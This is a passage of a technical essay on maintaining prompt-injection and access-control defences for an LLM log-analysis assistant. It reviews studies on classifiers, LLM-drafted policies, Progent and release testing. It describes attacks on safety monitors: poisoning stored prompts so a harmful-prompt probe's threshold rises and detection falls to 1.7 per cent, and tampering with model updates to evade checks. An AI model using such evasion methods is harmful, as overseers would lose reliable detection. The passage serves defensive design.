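Attackers can then target the stored prompts. If an attacker slips ten harmful prompts with very high scores into a set of 1,000, those ten use up the whole 1 per cent allowance and the new threshold rises to their level. In Shire and Kim's test of this attack, the probe caught at most 1.7 per cent of harmful prompts. They also simulated an attacker who controls the model update itself. In some runs, this attacker reduced detection of one category of harm without triggering either of the checks that need no new labels. A test on labelled harmful prompts revealed the change, so the team needs to keep both the stored prompts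 and the labelled harmful ones, and restrict who can edit them.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, report a much larger failure. When they added artificial noise to the values that a toxicity classifier reads, its AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, no better than guessing. The classifier was highly confident in 72 per cent of its mistakes. They describe the noise as a shift of about 1 degree, but if they added it to each of 896 dimensions, as in their formula, its total size would be 0.02 × √896, or about 0.6 of the original vector's length. That would shift the vector by about 31 degrees. They also caution that real updates may behave differently, and the updates in Shire and Kim's study did. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining the classifier after every model update, but checking the threshold first is quicker and may often be enough.

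The back end's answers need a separate comparison. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six updates on six benchmarks and found that a new version can be more accurate on average but fail on cases that the old one got right. No single signal, such as the new model's confidence, reliably predicted which cases would get worse. If a new model solves 460 of 500 past investigations and the old one solved 450, the update may have fixed 25 cases and broken 15. An expert should examine those 15 before release.

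### The upkeep of four defences

| Defence | Regular work | Likely result of neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Template replacement | An expert adds or revises a template for each type of question | Refusals, or answers based on old instructions |
| Trained classifier | Someone collects and labels new examples, retrains the classifier and resets its threshold | More missed attacks or false refusals |
| Hand-written access policies | A specialist updates the rules for each tool, role and data source | Access that is too broad or too narrow |
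| Policies drafted by an LLM | People review drafts, maintain tests and approve wider permissions | Plausible rules that nobody has checked |

Templates are the easiest to review because a forensic expert can read them without learning a programming language. Their upkeep grows with the number of question types. Disk links may need only one new template, but the expert also has to revise the general intrusion template to cover the new event.

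A classifier doesn't need a new entry for each question, but it may need examples of harmless questions about disk links. These should come from real analysts, because in Shire and Kim's earlier study of injection detectors, extra training examples barely helped with harmless prompts written in a different style.

Hand-written policies can enforce exact limits, but developers often get them wrong. In *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 228 public software projects that use one of three policy languages. Depending on the language, 41 to 56 per cent of the projects' own policies failed the language's official validator. Some of these projects may be demonstrations or unmaintained, so the failure rate in well-run companies could be lower.

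A policy can pass a validator and still be wrong. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the example of an LLM writing a policy to let developers read project files. It might allow everything matching "project-\*" instead of "project-data/\*", which would also open a folder called "project-passwords". Hand-written policies are hard to verify too, according to the paper.

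Maintenance work also grows with the number of policies. Tallam and Miller expect companies that use CaMeL with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. They recommend shared modules, a visual editor and a declarative language such as Rego, in which policy writers state what the system permits and the software works out how to check it. They don't measure how much work these would save.

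### Can an LLM write the policies?

Mostofa and colleagues also had LLMs write new policies from each project's code, comments and documentation. After automatic repairs, 99 to 100 per cent passed the validator. Other LLMs then used the same material to write test requests, each with an expected decision to allow or deny. Policies written in the OpenFGA language matched 98 to nearly 100 per cent of these decisions, but those in Cedar matched only 82 to 87 per cent and those in Rego 76 to 80 per cent. Human reviewers found 92 to 97 per cent of 390 sampled test cases correct, so faulty tests probably explain only part of the disagreement. Both sets of LLMs could also misread a comment in the same way, and the policy would then pass a wrong test.

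Each project took about five minutes and cost between $0.55 and $1.57. At that price, a company could generate a new draft after every change, and most of the cost would be the specialist's review time.

*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) tests how well an LLM translates 372 written access rules into Rego. With a single prompt, the LLM produced a correct policy for 15.3 per cent of the rules. This rose to 50.3 per cent with a pipeline that splits each rule into parts, checks the parts against a list of permitted terms, and tests and repairs the code. Code that breaks a style rule counts as a failure even if it makes the right decisions.

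Some of the single-prompt errors were dangerous. The code can apply a rule about "the assigned nurse" to any nurse, or drop a condition such as "for their team". It was wrong for 62.5 per cent of the rules that denied access, often because it never actively prohibited the action. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy write that their safeguards reduced such failures to zero, but they also report correct code for only 87.5 per cent of the denial rules.

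Their list of permitted terms would help in the disk link example. If someone writes a rule about disk links before the list includes them, the pipeline can stop and report what is missing to the administrator. A less restricted LLM might invent a field name, and the resulting rule would never match a real event.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use an LLM to draft a separate policy for each task, which ordinary code enforces at every tool call, much as in ClawGuard. As the agent learns more, the LLM can also propose an updated policy, and an SMT solver compares it with the current one. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the update takes effect automatically only when

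A(new) ⊆ A(old)

so that the new policy allows nothing the old one refused. Any other update requires approval.

Progent cut the attack success rate on two benchmarks, from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on ASB. In these tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every policy expansion to represent a careless user. The AgentDojo rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, and the ASB rate fell to zero when the rules included extra human input.

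Progent removes the need to write a policy for every possible task, but people still have to approve policy expansions. Shi and colleagues consider this a small burden because only 6 per cent of updates in their AgentDojo experiments were expansions. At that rate, if a company ran 200 tasks a day with three updates each, someone would have to make 36 decisions a day. People must also maintain the company's permanent rules by hand, and these override the rules for a single task. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for depending on complete and correct manual policies, and for adding a possible weakness by letting an LLM update them. Like ClawGuard and CaMeL, Progent wouldn't correct a false verdict about disk links.

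The solver comparison could also help with ordinary maintenance. When an engineer edits a permanent policy, the solver can determine whether the new version allows any call that the old one refused. A second person would then have to approve only the edits that allow such calls. Edits that only narrow access would not need this security approval, but they would still need tests for false refusals.

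### Should the two parts be separate?

Separating the two parts lets a team replace the front end's classifier without touching the forensic rules, or change the back end's LLM without rewriting the access policy. Auditors can inspect a small front end by itself, and each part can run with only the permissions it needs.

The drawback in the disk link example is that both parts depend on the same knowledge about log events, so neither can change safely without the other. Sculley and colleagues at Google described similar problems before LLMs, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). Technical debt is the future work that a convenient shortcut creates. They described the coupling in machine learning systems as "changing anything changes everything", and warned about other systems using a model's output without the model's owners knowing.

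Security also rarely fits into one module. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026), a catalogue of 12 design patterns for agents, calls it a crosscutting concern, meaning one that affects many parts of a program. Yu examined ZeroClaw, an open-source agent framework, and found security code in 104 of its 200 files. The framework had three separate mechanisms for limiting how often an action can run and three for checking that a file path stays inside the permitted folder. An engineer who fixes one path check could easily leave the same flaw in the other two.

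The problem grew as ZeroClaw expanded from 91 files to 200 over four versions. The share of files containing security code barely changed, from 51 per cent to 52 per cent, so the number of such files more than doubled. Yu found them by searching for terms such as "auth" and "deny", so the count may include incidental uses, and ZeroClaw is only one project. The duplicated checks are stronger evidence of a maintenance problem than these percentages.

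Yu proposes writing each check once as an "aspect", a piece of code that runs automatically wherever a developer adds a short annotation. In a small reconstruction of ZeroClaw's code, this replaced about 195 lines of rate-limiting code with eight annotations and one shared module. But a shared module helps only if developers use it. ZeroClaw already had a standard way to report events, and 68 files bypassed it.

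For the log assistant, this suggests making the front end and back end separate programs with their own permissions, but having both get the list of event types from the same source and call the same code to check a path or an account. But one wrong definition would then affect both parts, so someone other than its author should write some of the tests.

It must also be clear who owns each part of the system. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that the most reliable controls use the least accessible languages, so only programmers or administrators can write them. The forensic expert who knows why a disk link is dangerous may be unable to edit the rule that detects it. Written policies in a shared format can help, though agreeing on them takes time. In an exercise described in *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026), participants spent enough time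 finding conflicts and overlaps between policies that the team built tools to automate the search. For the log assistant, the forensic expert could own the definitions, the security team could own the permissions and thresholds, and one release manager could decide whether to put a new version into service.

### A routine for releases

The central element is a single versioned file of definitions. The entry for disk links might look like this:

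| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Event | CreateDiskLink |
| Meaning | Someone created a web link to a copy of a disk |
| Fields outsiders can write | Link name |
| Suspicious when | The account has never shared a disk before, or the link has no expiry date |
| Questions it supports | Signs of intrusion; disks shared |
| Owner and reviewer | Forensics; cloud engineering |

Software can generate the front end's menu, the back end's list of event types and some of the tests from this file. Each request should carry the file's version number, and the back end should reject requests with a version it doesn't have. If three versions of each part could mix freely, the team would have nine combinations to test. Releasing matching versions together reduces that to three.

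The tests need four collections: known attacks, honest questions in many wordings, past investigations with agreed answers, and new cases for the latest change. For disk links, the new cases should include a theft, a legitimate share and a link whose name contains an injected instruction. A collection of 300 honest questions is more than enough to detect a jump in false refusals from 1 to 15 per cent. But a rise from 1 to 2 per cent would mean about six refusals instead of three, which could be chance, so detecting smaller shifts requires a larger collection.

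Fixed rules need tests too. *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that a deterministic rule can still be wrong, and recommends coverage tests, mutation tests and scenarios by independent authors. Coverage tests confirm that each rule has at least one test case that uses it. In a mutation test, the team breaks a rule, for example by deleting the one for disk links, and checks that a test fails. If every test still passes, the tests would also miss that mistake in a real release.

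After the tests, the team can run the new version alongside the old one for a few nights without showing analysts its answers. An expert reviews every case where the two versions disagree. A few analysts then use the new version before everyone else does. The team should decide beforehand what would stop the release, such as one missed theft in the test cases or a false-refusal rate above 2 per cent. A block against an attack in progress may have to skip these stages, but it should expire automatically unless someone reviews it.

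Rollback should restore the definitions, templates, policies, thresholds and model version together. An old threshold with a new model could recreate the failure that Shire and Kim measured. The old definitions don't include disk links, so the rule that treats unknown events as unreadable must stay in force after a rollback. If the company rents its model, it can restore the old version only while the provider still offers it.

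Most of this routine corresponds to provisions in ETSI's standard, where "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation:

| Step | ETSI provision | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Keep definitions, prompts and models under version control | 5.2.1-2 | Shall |
| Record changes to prompts and configuration | 5.2.4-3 | Should |
| Re-run evaluations on released models before using them | 5.2.3-3 | Shall |
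| Repeat security testing after a major update, as for a new model | 5.4.1-2 | Should |
| Get previews and versioned access from the model's developer | 5.4.1-3 | Should |
| Tell users before updating a model | 5.2.3-4 | Shall |
| Log system and user actions | 5.4.2-1 | Shall |
| Watch for sudden or gradual changes in behaviour | 5.4.2-4 | Should |
| Be able to restore a known good state | 5.2.1-3.1 | Should |

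The provisions on updates don't clearly cover the disk link, because the provider changed its logs and nobody updated the AI system. Monitoring could catch the problem only if the team monitors the incoming data as well as the assistant's answers, because an assistant that had never learned about disk links could keep reporting quiet nights at its usual rate.
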